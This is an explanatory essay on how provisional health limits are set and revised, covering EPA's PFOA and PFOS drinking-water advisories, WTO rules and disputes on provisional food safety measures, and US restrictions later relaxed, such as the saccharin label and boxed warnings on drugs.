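PFOA and PFOS belong to the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a class of thousands of synthetic chemicals. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s, for example in nonstick coatings, because they repel water and withstand heat. They break down very slowly because of their strong carbon-fluorine bonds.

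According to EPA's *Lifetime Drinking Water Health Advisories for Four Perfluoroalkyl Substances* (2022), health concerns grew only in the early 2000s, after the discovery of PFOA and PFOS in human blood. By then almost everyone had been exposed. National surveys found PFOA in up to 98% of Americans' blood samples, so researchers had no unexposed group and had to compare people with higher and lower levels.

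Animal experiments could also mislead, because the same daily dose of PFOA builds up to much higher levels in people than in mice. A female mouse eliminates half its PFOA in 17 days, while a person takes 3.8 years. The first national drinking water survey to include PFAS ran from 2013 to 2015 and recorded PFOA only at concentrations of 20 ppt or more.

Exposure to PFOA fell before the United States had any binding national limit for PFAS in drinking water. In 2006 EPA invited eight large companies to stop making and using PFOA by the end of 2015, and all eight stopped making it. The average PFOA concentration in Americans' blood dropped from 5.2 micrograms per litre in 1999–2000 to 1.4 in 2017–2018.

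### The provisional advisories of 2009

EPA wrote its first advisories on PFAS in drinking water after finding the chemicals in sewage sludge that farmers had spread on fields in Alabama. *Provisional Health Advisories for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctane Sulfonate (PFOS)* (2009) called the human studies inconclusive and relied on animal studies.

For PFOA, EPA used an experiment on pregnant mice, in which the most sensitive effect was a heavier liver. A cautious estimate of the dose that produces a 10% effect was 0.46 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. EPA divided this by the usual 10 for differences between people, by 3 in case human tissue reacts more strongly than mouse tissue, and by 81 because people retain PFOA much longer than mice do. The combined factor of 2,430 gives a dose of about 190 nanograms per kilogram a day.

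EPA then imagined a child weighing 10 kilograms who drinks a litre of water a day. It let water supply only 20% of the permitted dose, leaving the rest for food, dust and other sources:

190 × 10 × 0.2 ÷ 1 = 380 nanograms per litre, which EPA rounded to 400.

EPA based the PFOS limit on a study in which monkeys received 0.03 milligrams per kilogram a day for six months without harm. Monkeys retain PFOS for longer than mice retain PFOA, so the combined factor was only 390. The calculation gives 154 ppt, which EPA rounded up to 200, raising the limit by 30%.

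The Intercept (2016) explains that these short-term advisories assumed people would drink the contaminated water for only weeks or months. EPA promised to update them as more information became available but set no date, and they remained its only national figures for more than seven years.

New Jersey's figure shows how much the assumed duration of exposure mattered. The state recommended a limit of 40 ppt for PFOA, a tenth of EPA's figure, according to *EPA C8 Documents*, a page by Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, a law firm that represents people exposed to the chemical. The firm argues that a long-term limit has to be much lower because PFOA accumulates in the blood. PFOA has a half-life of 3.8 years, so someone who starts drinking contaminated water reaches only about 17% of the eventual blood level after a year.

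### From 400 to 70

In May 2016, EPA replaced the provisional figures with a single figure of 70 ppt for PFOA and PFOS combined, this time assuming that people would drink the water all their lives. EPA still relied on animal studies, but now used ones that found harm to the offspring of exposed mice and rats.

Drinking water in dozens of communities immediately exceeded the new figure. EPA advised their water suppliers to take more samples, consult the state regulator and tell customers about the risk and the remedies, according to AMWA, an association of large water suppliers. The advisory was not binding, but several states based their own enforceable standards on it, as the legal news site JD Supra notes. EPA's later revisions therefore had more serious consequences in those states than an advisory was supposed to have.

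### The 2022 calculation

For the next revision, EPA turned to studies of people. Researchers had measured PFOA in the blood of five-year-olds and, two years later, measured the same children's antibodies against tetanus. Children with more PFOA had fewer antibodies, although all had been vaccinated. A low antibody count may leave a child less protected, though it is not itself an illness.

EPA's *Interim Drinking Water Health Advisory* (2022) converted the blood measurements into a daily dose using a model of how the body absorbs and loses PFOA. EPA divided that dose by 10 to allow for differences between people. It needed no factor for applying animal results to humans because the subjects were human. It added none for the length of the study, because exposure in early childhood can cause the damage, and none for gaps in the data, because it considered the research on PFOA comprehensive.

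The resulting reference dose, meaning the daily amount that EPA considers unlikely to cause appreciable harm over a lifetime, was 0.0015 nanograms per kilogram. Children under five who drink a lot of water take in 0.0701 litres per kilogram a day, and EPA again reserved 80% of the dose for other sources. The advisory level was therefore

0.0015 ÷ 0.0701 × 0.2 = 0.004 nanograms per litre.

The limit fell because the dose used as its starting point was much lower, not because of extra caution in the uncertainty factors, whose total had shrunk from 2,430 in 2009 to 10. After correction for how long people retain PFOA, the mouse study implied that people could take in about 5,700 nanograms per kilogram a day before their livers grew noticeably. The corresponding dose for weaker immunity in the vaccine study was 0.015, or 380,000 times lower.

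EPA labelled the 2022 figures "interim" because it had taken the inputs from a draft that a panel of its Science Advisory Board was reviewing. The panel generally supported the draft's conclusions but wanted more analysis before EPA settled on a reference dose. EPA published the figures anyway, citing a "pressing need" to inform health officials that the 2016 figure was far too high.

### A limit that laboratories cannot measure

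EPA expected approved laboratories to report concentrations reliably only down to 4 ppt. That is 1,000 times the interim advisory level for PFOA and 200 times the level for PFOS.

If a town had two wells, one with 3 ppt of PFOA and the other with 0.003 ppt, the laboratory would report "not detected" for both, even though the first was at 750 times the advisory level and the second met it. Any detection meant that the water exceeded the advisory, but a result of "not detected" did not show whether the water met it.

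Treatment had the same problem. Activated carbon can remove more than 99% of PFOA under good conditions. A supplier that starts with 10 ppt and removes 99% still has 0.1 ppt, which is 25 times the advisory level. To comply, it would have to remove 99.96%, and it could not check whether it had. Engineers could not design a plant to meet that level, nor could contractors sensibly guarantee it.

A supplier could still test down to 4 ppt and deal first with any source where it found PFAS. It could install filters, blend the water with cleaner water or switch to another well. EPA (2022) advised that the lower the level, the lower the risk, which was useful because it gave suppliers a reason to make partial reductions. But this advice set no target, so a supplier could have followed it without the figure of 0.004 ppt.

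Water suppliers objected to the effect on public trust. According to Water Finance & Management's *EPA announces new drinking water health advisories for PFAS*, AMWA questioned how suppliers could assure customers that water was safe "even when results indicate PFAS is undetectable". They could not, and they could not have done so before the advisory either, though fewer people knew it then. Keeping the 70 ppt figure would have avoided the confusion by reassuring people with evidence that EPA no longer believed.

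The American Water Works Association (AWWA), another suppliers' group, complained that the figures did not reflect the draft recommendations of EPA's own experts. Its criticism of the PFOA figure had merit, since EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2025) gives a final reference dose of 0.03 nanograms per kilogram a day, 20 times the draft value. The assessment draws on studies of birth weight and cholesterol as well as vaccine response. EPA's *Historical PFOA and PFOS Health Effects Science Documents* now lists the interim advisories as outdated.

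With the final reference dose, the 2022 formula gives about 0.09 ppt. By that standard, the interim advisory was about 20 times too strict, but the 70 ppt it replaced was about 800 times too loose. EPA was right to withdraw the old figure without waiting for the review. It could have made the replacement more useful by pairing the health estimate with an action level of 4 ppt, which suppliers could measure.

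### The binding limit of 2024

In April 2024, after publishing a proposal and taking comments, EPA adopted a legal limit of 4 ppt each for PFOA and PFOS. US drinking water law separates a goal, which depends only on health, from the enforceable limit, which also depends on what is feasible. EPA set the goal for both chemicals at zero. The limit is the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure, so a supplier that fails a test can rely on the result, and it must tell customers within 30 days.

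Limits based on what laboratories can measure can be the same for two chemicals that pose very different risks. EPA's cancer estimate for PFOA comes mainly from a study of kidney cancer in people aged 55 to 74. Its estimate for PFOS comes from tumours in female rats, according to EPA (2025). An 80-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day of water containing 4 ppt of either chemical takes in 0.1 nanograms per kilogram of body weight daily. At that dose, EPA's figures imply a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 340 from PFOA and 1 in 250,000 from PFOS. Such estimates are deliberately cautious, and the true risks may be much lower. A limit based only on cancer risk would still have been hundreds of times stricter for PFOA than for PFOS.

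The rule covers about 66,000 water systems. They must finish initial testing by April 2027 and meet the limits by April 2029, a deadline that includes a two-year extension for building treatment plants. Full compliance would come 20 years after the first provisional advisory.

### Delay and litigation since 2025

In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give suppliers until 2031 to meet them. It also planned to repeal the 2024 rule's limits on three other PFAS and on mixtures of those three with a fourth. Some of these chemicals are replacements for PFOA and PFOS.

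EPA first tried to remove the additional limits in September 2025, when it asked a federal appeals court to strike them down. It argued that it had issued them without following the law's public comment procedures. The court refused in January 2026 because the argument was not clear enough to decide without a full hearing, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Skipping a step to tighten a limit faster can thus give a later administration grounds for trying to remove it.

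EPA published both changes as proposals in May 2026. *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (EPA, 2026) gives mostly practical reasons for allowing more time. The price of construction materials for water equipment rose by more than 20% between 2024 and 2025, filter material is arriving late, and water suppliers are short of qualified operators. Very small systems might save at least 40% per household if they could use filters at the tap instead of central treatment, but the certification standard for those filters does not yet guarantee water at or below 4 ppt.

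A supplier would have to apply for the extension, and if its latest tests showed 12 ppt or more of either chemical, it would have to take interim measures such as providing filter jugs or another source of water. EPA chose 12 ppt partly because it is within the usual range of state standards, and asked the public whether two more years of exposure at that level would be an unreasonable risk. By EPA's kidney cancer estimate, if risk builds up evenly over 70 years, drinking water with 12 ppt of PFOA instead of 4 for two years adds a risk of about 1 in 6,000 for each person, or about 17 cancers in a town of 100,000.

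According to Mondaq, environmental groups object that the two proposals put the interests of industry and water suppliers ahead of public health. The suppliers' associations, AWWA and AMWA, are challenging the 2024 rule in court alongside manufacturers, including the chemical company Chemours, but they support regulating PFAS. WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* (2026) reports that they want the court to send the rule back to EPA while leaving it in force, to avoid disrupting work that suppliers have already begun.

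The court heard the case on 18 September 2026. NRDC, an environmental group defending the rule, estimates in *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead in Drinking Water* that a decision usually takes another 6 to 12 months. On 8 October, EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) still described the extension as a proposal, so the limit was still 4 ppt and the deadline was still April 2029.

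## Provisional food safety measures under world trade law

EPA had no deadline for reviewing its provisional 2009 PFAS figures. By contrast, under world trade law, governments may restrict food imports on incomplete evidence only while they look for better evidence, and they must review the restriction within a reasonable time. An exporting country can bring a case against a government that neglects these duties, but since the end of 2019 the losing side has been able to block the ruling by appealing to a tribunal that no longer functions.

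### The bargain between importers and exporters

The rules are in the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), which came into force when the WTO was established in January 1995. Sanitary measures protect people and animals, for example from pesticide residues or cattle diseases, and phytosanitary measures protect plants from pests and disease.

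Each WTO member chooses its own level of protection, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence. It also may not restrict trade more than that level requires or discriminate arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions prevail.

Suppose one country accepts a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 from a pesticide on fruit, while its neighbour accepts only 1 in a million. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the neighbour may set a limit ten times lower. Exporters cannot object that this limit is too cautious, but they can object if the neighbour never estimated the risk, or if it bans the fruit when testing each shipment would be practical, much less disruptive and just as safe.

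A risk assessment for a plant pest must estimate how likely the pest is to arrive and spread, not just whether it could. Governments may rely on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. They can also adopt an international standard, in which case they are presumed to comply with the agreement. For food, these standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body run by two United Nations agencies.

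Some hazards are too new or too little studied for a proper assessment. Article 5.7 of the agreement lets governments act against them provisionally.

### The four conditions

A panel, usually of three people, hears each WTO dispute. Until December 2019 either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members. In the WTO's *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999), the Appellate Body read four conditions into the two sentences of Article 5.7:

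1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet the first two conditions to adopt a provisional measure and the other two to keep it. If it fails any of the four, it loses the protection of Article 5.7.

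The dispute was about fruit and nuts that might carry the codling moth. Japan banned them but would lift the ban on a product if the exporting country proved that a treatment, usually fumigation with methyl bromide, worked. Exporters had to repeat the tests for each additional variety, so approval for one kind of apple did not cover another. The United States argued that Japan had no good evidence that variety made any difference.

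Japan replied that the testing rule was at least a valid provisional measure, because it was gathering information from each variety it imported. The Appellate Body accepted that governments must seek information but need not obtain any particular result. But the information they seek must help assess the risk, and Japan's did not address whether fumigation worked less well on some varieties than on others.

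Japan had also waited too long to review its measure. The Appellate Body ruled that a reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the missing information is to get, and it set no maximum. The panel had found that the information Japan needed would be relatively easy to collect, yet Japan had not reviewed the measure in the almost four years since the agreement took effect. By the same reasoning, a government waiting for evidence like the cancer records of the atomic bomb survivors could take much longer.

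### When evidence is insufficient

Japan lost on the requirements to seek more information and review its measure, so the Appellate Body did not have to decide when evidence is "insufficient". Most later disputes depended on that question. The limits of precaution had come up a year earlier, in *EC – Hormones* (1998).

The United States and Canada complained about the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Community defended the ban under the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against serious harm before the science is certain. It did not present the ban as provisional. The Appellate Body found that Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle, but that the principle does not excuse a measure that breaks the agreement's other rules. The Community lost because its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general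 but did not assess the residues in meat. A government that wants to act early must therefore either produce a risk assessment or accept the duties that come with a provisional measure.

In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body ruled that scientific evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and that uncertainty alone does not meet this test. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards surrounded by a 500-metre buffer zone. Japan argued that some questions about the disease remained unresolved, but researchers had studied it extensively, and the evidence pointed to a negligible risk from ripe, healthy apples.

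The difference can be small in practice. Suppose experts' estimates of the probability that a hazard is real range from 2% to 20%, as in the earlier example. If they have enough data to produce those estimates properly, the evidence is probably sufficient under *Japan – Apples*. The government can still guard against the higher figure by choosing a strict level of protection, but it must then defend the measure with a full risk assessment.

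In *EC – Biotech* (2006), a panel applied this test to bans by six European Community member states on genetically modified crops that the Community had approved. The Community's scientific committees had assessed the crops and did not change their conclusions after considering the states' objections. The panel therefore held that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, so the bans did not qualify as provisional. No party appealed the ruling. Taken strictly, this reasoning would make it hard to act provisionally on a product that regulators had already assessed, even if a new hazard then came to light.

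The Appellate Body dealt with that problem in *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), the sequel to the hormones case. After losing in 1998, the Community commissioned new studies. In 2003 it made its ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol, and provisional for the other five. It then challenged the United States and Canada for keeping the trade sanctions they had imposed after the first case. The panel decided that sufficient evidence becomes insufficient only when a "critical mass" of new findings calls the fundamentals of existing knowledge into question.

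The Appellate Body rejected this test as too inflexible, because science usually advances without overturning its foundations. A government may act provisionally when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing research still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. The government must also identify the missing information and explain how it intends to obtain it.

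This ruling is the most useful for hazards discovered late. Under the Appellate Body's test, a government could restrict an approved food additive after one good study linked it to kidney damage, while researchers tried to replicate the result. The panel's test would probably have required the government to wait for several more studies. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the five provisional hormone bans met its own test. In 2009 the United States and the Community settled their dispute with a deal on beef imports.

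### Food from Fukushima

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, South Korea required extra radiation tests on some Japanese food. In 2012 it banned pollock and cod from certain prefectures. In September 2013 it extended the extra tests to fish and livestock products and banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. Japan complained to the WTO in 2015 about the extra tests, the 2012 bans, and the 2013 ban as it applied to 28 products.

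The WTO's *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (2019) reports the panel's findings of February 2018. The panel found that the 2011 and 2012 measures were no more trade-restrictive than necessary when Korea adopted them, but had become so by the time of the dispute. It found that most of the 2013 measures were too restrictive from the start, and that Korea had not met the four conditions for provisional measures.

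The distinction between adopting a measure and keeping it makes sense, because a precaution that is right when a government adopts it can become excessive just because the evidence improves. In the weeks after the accident, nobody could know which foods would be contaminated, and the burden of broad precautions was small compared with the possible harm. Years later, Japan had many test results.

In April 2019 the Appellate Body reversed the panel on the main points. Korea had defined its level of protection by three aims: to keep exposure from food below 1 mSv a year, to keep it as low as reasonably achievable, and to keep radioactivity in food at the levels found in the ordinary environment. Japan proposed testing only for caesium, and the panel found that this would keep doses below 1 mSv a year. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had in effect ignored the other two aims. It also faulted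 the panel for comparing contamination in samples of Japanese and other food without properly considering whether conditions around Fukushima could contaminate food in future.

The Appellate Body declared the panel's findings under Article 5.7 void because Japan had never made a claim under that article. Korea could keep its measures, but the case did not establish how long a government may maintain provisional limits after a nuclear accident. It also showed the advantage of stating a level of protection partly in words. If Korea had specified only 1 mSv, Japan could have won by showing that a less restrictive measure met that number. A goal such as "as low as reasonably achievable" is harder to test, which helps both governments that sincerely want extra caution and those that want to keep out competitors.

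### Signs of disguised protection

Domestic producers gain when a government bans foreign food, so a ban may have little to do with safety. Officials seldom admit to a protectionist motive, so WTO panels have to infer it from the officials' actions.

*Australia – Salmon* (1998) is the classic example of a disguised restriction on trade. Australia banned fresh Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases, but allowed imports of bait herring and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a risk. A draft government report in 1995 recommended allowing some of the salmon, but the final version in 1996 recommended keeping the ban. Australia also had no comparably strict controls on moving salmon within the country. The panel and the Appellate Body concluded from these facts, and from the lack of a proper risk assessment, that the ban was such a restriction.

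In a more recent case, Panama restricted food from Costa Rica in 2019 and 2020. It mainly argued that the restrictions were provisional because the scientific evidence was insufficient, according to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024). A WTO panel rejected this argument in December 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules, Dispute Panel Says* (2024) reports several signs of unequal treatment. Panama blocked Costa Rican pineapples because of an insect, the pink hibiscus mealybug, but did not restrict Colombian avocados, though conditions for the pest were similar in Colombia. It extended the approvals of meat and dairy plants in Peru and New Zealand but not those of 16 plants in Costa Rica. It also delayed the Costa Rican renewals and failed to carry out the inspections they required.

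Panama had not clearly named the hazard that justified its suspension of banana imports. In its notice of appeal to the WTO (2025), Panama maintains that it aimed to keep out TR4, a strain of fungus that kills banana plants. The panel had concluded from Panama's notes to Costa Rica that the suspension addressed unspecified risks to plants, and it found no shortage of evidence about those risks. Requiring a country to name the hazard is sensible, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the evidence is insufficient or what research would help.

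The panel found that the strawberry ban, which Panama linked to the pesticide oxamyl, failed a different condition because Panama had not based it on the available pertinent information, which included two Codex guidelines. Panama objects that the guidelines are too general to count because they do not address this particular risk.

A government's failure to seek more evidence or review a provisional ban is weak evidence that the ban is disguised protectionism. Suppose that 20 of 100 provisional bans are protectionist, and that governments fail to review 80% of those and 40% of the honest ones. Then 16 protectionist and 32 honest bans go unreviewed, so a missing review raises the probability of protectionism from 20% to 33%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 50%. The signs may not be independent, though, because an agency with too few scientists might neither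 seek evidence nor review its rules.

Governments can also have mixed motives for food safety measures. In *EC – Hormones*, the original panel inferred disguised protection partly because Europe treated hormones far more strictly than two antibacterial drugs in pig feed. Europe had a beef surplus at the time, so keeping out imports was convenient. The Appellate Body agreed that the difference in treatment was arbitrary, but it reversed the finding of disguised protection. It pointed to real public anxiety after scandals over illegal hormones, and the ban applied to European farmers too.

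Panels can often avoid deciding whether a government acted out of protectionism or carelessness by asking whether a less restrictive measure would have protected people equally well. The Panama panel found that allowing imports under certain conditions would have done so. When such an alternative exists, a ban provides no extra safety.

Complaints give some idea of how common disputes are, but they do not measure protectionism. The WTO (2026) counts 640 concerns that members raised in its food safety and plant health committee between 1995 and the committee's November 2026 meeting. Members had reported 326 of them as resolved and another 75 as partly resolved, together 63% of the total. A resolved complaint may mean that the importer dropped an unjustified rule or that the exporter accepted a sound one. Counting national limits stricter than the Codex standard would not measure protectionism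 either, since the agreement allows countries to be more cautious. An empirical study would have to judge the reasons for each restriction, and the cases that reach a panel are too few and too unusual to show how often restrictions are protectionist.

### Whether the rules punish honest caution

Critics argue that governments can lose protective measures for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Lang (2008), in *SPS Provisional Measures*, argues that if a government restricts a food for good reasons but then fails to do the research, the remedy should be to require the research rather than to invalidate the restriction.

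The earlier arithmetic partly supports him, since an interim rule that prevents more expected harm than it causes is worth having even when officials neglect the research. But if they never do the research, the rule could remain for decades after it stopped being useful. The threat of losing the restriction gives the government a reason to do it. Ordering the government to finish by a deadline, and ending the restriction only if it fails to, would keep that incentive without immediately exposing people to the hazard.

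A WTO panel that finds a food safety measure in breach of the agreement recommends that the government bring it into line, but cannot strike down the law itself. The government normally has a reasonable period to comply, often around a year. A government that acted honestly could use the time to complete the missing risk assessment. Governments owe nothing for the trade they blocked before the ruling, so the penalty for a mistake is mild. This leniency also benefits dishonest governments, which can protect their producers for years while a case proceeds.

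Lang also argued that governments should sometimes be able to use Article 5.7 after completing a risk assessment, for example if new evidence appears or they discover a risk they had not considered. The Appellate Body's ruling in *US – Continued Suspension* the same year addressed much of this concern.

A broader objection is that the agreement restrains only excessive caution. A country that tightens a limit may have to defend it before a panel, but leaving a dangerous food on sale breaks no rule in the agreement. The agreement is one-sided because consumers harmed by a missed hazard can demand action from their own government, whereas foreign farmers harmed by a false alarm have no vote there. Still, a small country that fears an expensive dispute may not tighten a limit when it should. That effect would be hard to measure because the WTO has no record of rules that governments never propose.

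### Appeals without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, when it no longer had the three members it needed. The United States had blocked new appointments, arguing that the body had invented rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

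Members still have the right to appeal, and the WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore leave the case unresolved indefinitely by appealing. Panama did this on 24 January 2025, acknowledging in its notice that the Appellate Body had no members to hear the appeal. Costa Rica's milk producers, who have an interest in the outcome, called the restrictions a "protectionist policy disguised with health pretexts", according to Newsroom Panama's *Costa Rica Accuses Panama of Disguising Food Blockade* (2025).

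Panama refused Costa Rica's offer of arbitration as an alternative to the appeal. By January 2026, five years after Costa Rica started the case, trade had not improved and the two presidents had told their ministers to negotiate, as Q Costarica reported in *Panama and Costa Rica to seek new bilateral solution to normalize trade* (2026). The panel's reading of the four conditions may influence later panels, but it does not bind Panama.

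Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. Costa Rica and Mexico both participate. When Mexico challenged Costa Rica's restrictions on avocados, a panel found in April 2022 that Costa Rica's risk assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis, as Shields (2022) reported in *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*. Costa Rica did not appeal, and the WTO adopted the ruling the next month.

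Countries can also challenge food safety measures under regional trade agreements. In December 2024, a panel under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada found that Mexico had restricted genetically modified corn without an adequate risk assessment. The agreement has no appeal stage, and Mexico dropped the restrictions in February 2025.

WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final. This would prevent a government from stalling as Panama has, but it would also leave no way to correct a panel that sets the wrong test. If panel reports had been final in 2008, governments would have needed a "critical mass" of new findings to act provisionally on a food that regulators had already assessed.

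## Limits relaxed when the hazard seemed smaller

World trade law requires governments to review provisional food restrictions within a reasonable time. Most safety limits have no such requirement, so one that turns out to be too strict can stay in force until somebody has a reason to reopen it. Authorities relaxed three of the four US restrictions below after 7 to 23 years, and the relaxation of the fourth was still a proposal in late October 2026.

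| Suspected hazard | Restriction | Basis for relaxing it | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer from saccharin | Warning label, 1977 | Research on how the rat tumours arose | 23 years |
| Psychiatric harm from varenicline | Boxed warning, 2009 | A randomised trial of 8,144 people | 7 years |
| Heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from menopausal hormones | Boxed warnings, 2003 | A fresh review of existing research | 22 years |
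| Cancer from low doses of radiation | Duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | An executive order and complaints about cost | About 50 years |

### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA announced a ban on saccharin, an artificial sweetener on sale since 1900, because Canadian experiments had found extra bladder tumours in male rats. ACSH, an advocacy group that considers saccharin safe, explains that the Delaney Clause, a provision of US food law, required the agency to ban any synthetic food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals.

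The clause made no allowance for dose. In a 2022 review published by Taylor & Francis, Krewski and colleagues report that the rats ate diets containing up to 7.5% saccharin over two generations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin’s mostly sweet following* (2010), the doses that caused cancer made up 3% or more of the diet. For a person who eats 500 grams of food a day by dry weight, 3% would be 15 grams of saccharin, or several hundred packets of sweetener.

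The government had already banned cyclamate, a rival sweetener, in 1970, so a saccharin ban would have left dieters and diabetics with no artificial sweetener. After a public outcry, Congress blocked the ban while researchers studied saccharin further, but required a cancer warning on products. Reason's *Saccharin Saga* adds that shops had to post warning signs.

Researchers eventually worked out why the rats developed tumours. At very high doses, sodium saccharin irritates a rat's bladder, and the lining responds by producing new cells faster, which makes tumours more likely. Human urine has a different composition, so the same process does not occur in people. The explanation also removed the reason to assume that every small dose adds some risk, because saccharin does not react with DNA and a dose too small to irritate the bladder should not start the process even in a rat.

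The World Health Organization's cancer agency accepted this explanation in 1999, according to OEHHA, California's office for assessing environmental health hazards. The US National Toxicology Program put saccharin on its list of carcinogens in 1981 and removed it in May 2000. That December, Congress repealed the warning label. KUNC (2010) reported that EPA kept saccharin on a separate list of hazardous substances until 2010, seven years after food and drink companies petitioned for its removal.

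Scientists disagreed about removing saccharin from the list, and in 1997 the toxicology programme's advisory board voted 4 to 3 against it. Michael Jacobson, who ran a consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), called the removal a serious mistake. In CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, he cited animal tumours in other organs, which the bladder mechanism would not explain, and a National Cancer Institute study linking artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer in people. CSPI acknowledges that other human studies found no risk. The National Cancer Institute later said that human studies had shown no consistent evidence of a link, according to AFP's *US removes saccharin from hazards list* (2010).

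The label burdened consumers little, since anyone who wanted saccharin could still buy it. Aspartame arrived in 1981 and soon took most of the market, partly because of worries that saccharin caused cancer and partly because aspartame tasted better.

### Varenicline

The FDA approved varenicline (Chantix), a drug that helps people stop smoking, in 2006. It added a boxed warning in 2009 after patients reported suicidal thoughts and aggressive or erratic behaviour, according to Psychiatric News' *Industry Briefs*.

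Such reports were a reason to investigate, but they could not show that varenicline was responsible, because giving up nicotine can itself make people irritable and depressed, and smokers are more likely than other people to have a mental illness. The FDA therefore also required a trial with comparison groups. The trial, EAGLES, which the manufacturer Pfizer ran with GlaxoSmithKline, randomly assigned 8,144 people to varenicline, bupropion (another stop-smoking drug), nicotine replacement or a placebo. Pharmafile's *FDA removes black box warning on Pfizer’s anti-smoking medication* (2016) reports that patients on varenicline did not have significantly more psychiatric side effects than those on nicotine patches or placebo.

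Pfizer and the FDA interpreted parts of the data differently, and the agency's advisers were also divided. The Hospitalist reports that 10 of 19 committee members voted to remove the boxed warning, 4 to modify it and 5 to keep it. The FDA removed it on 16 December 2016. The same day, it answered a 2014 petition from Public Citizen, a consumer group, for a stronger warning and new restrictions.

The trial could not rule out rare reactions, because each group had about 2,000 people, and a reaction that never appears among 2,000 people could still affect as many as 1 in 700. The FDA kept an ordinary warning on the label because some patients did have psychiatric side effects, especially those with a history of mental illness.

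The boxed warning may have done considerable harm by discouraging smokers from taking a drug that would have helped them quit. Suppose, using invented figures, that it put off 100,000 smokers a year and that the drug would have helped 5 in 100 of them quit for good. Then 5,000 more people a year would have kept smoking, or 35,000 over the seven years. Nobody would have reported these cases to the FDA as drug reactions, because these smokers never took the drug.

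### Menopausal hormone therapy

In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The treatment relieves symptoms of menopause, and many people assumed it also prevented heart disease and dementia. The Women's Health Initiative tested these assumptions in more than 26,000 women. Its first results, in 2002, linked hormone pills to more strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, and in 2003 the FDA put boxed warnings on oestrogen products.

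A large randomised trial is much stronger evidence than rat tumours or case reports. But Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025) notes that the women in this trial were 63 on average. Women usually seek treatment about ten years earlier. Younger women have fewer strokes to begin with, so, as with Vioxx, the same percentage increase in risk would cause fewer extra cases among them. The boxed warning did not distinguish between age groups, and JoAnn Manson, one of the trial's investigators, told OPB that it scared everyone away.

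On 10 November 2025 the US health department (HHS, 2025) announced that the FDA was starting to remove most of these warnings. The FDA would remove those about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, but keep the one about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products. It later reported that 29 companies had proposed new labels at its request and that it had approved the first six.

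The officials' account of the evidence was one-sided. HHS said that the original trial had found a statistically non-significant increase in breast cancer, according to Medical Economics (2025). Chance could have produced that increase, but the result does not rule out a real one. Longer follow-up of the same women found a clear increase in breast cancer with combined pills and a decrease with oestrogen alone. In response to the announcement, a cancer specialists' society warned that women who have had breast cancer should still avoid hormones that act on the whole body, Consultant360 reports.

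Critics also objected to the process. The FDA had reviewed the literature, held an expert panel in July and invited public comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*. But FDA commissioner Marty Makary had chosen the panel's members specially, and most of them already favoured the treatment. Critics wanted a standing advisory committee to examine the evidence, as one had for varenicline. It might well have supported warnings that varied by age and type of hormone, which would fit the trial results better than either the old label or a general removal of the warning.

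The FDA estimates that fear of cancer and heart disease led millions of women to avoid hormone replacement therapy, according to ABC News' *FDA removes 'black box' warning label on hormone replacement therapy for menopause* (2025). Makary put the number at tens of millions. Some of these women went without relief they could have had at low risk. Others were older or already ill, and avoiding the therapy may have protected them, so neither figure measures the harm the warnings did.

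### US radiation rules since 2025

The push to relax US radiation rules began with an executive order, signed by President Trump on 23 May 2025, that aimed to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose adds risk, and the rule that employers must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). It also directed the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which employers would need few further precautions.

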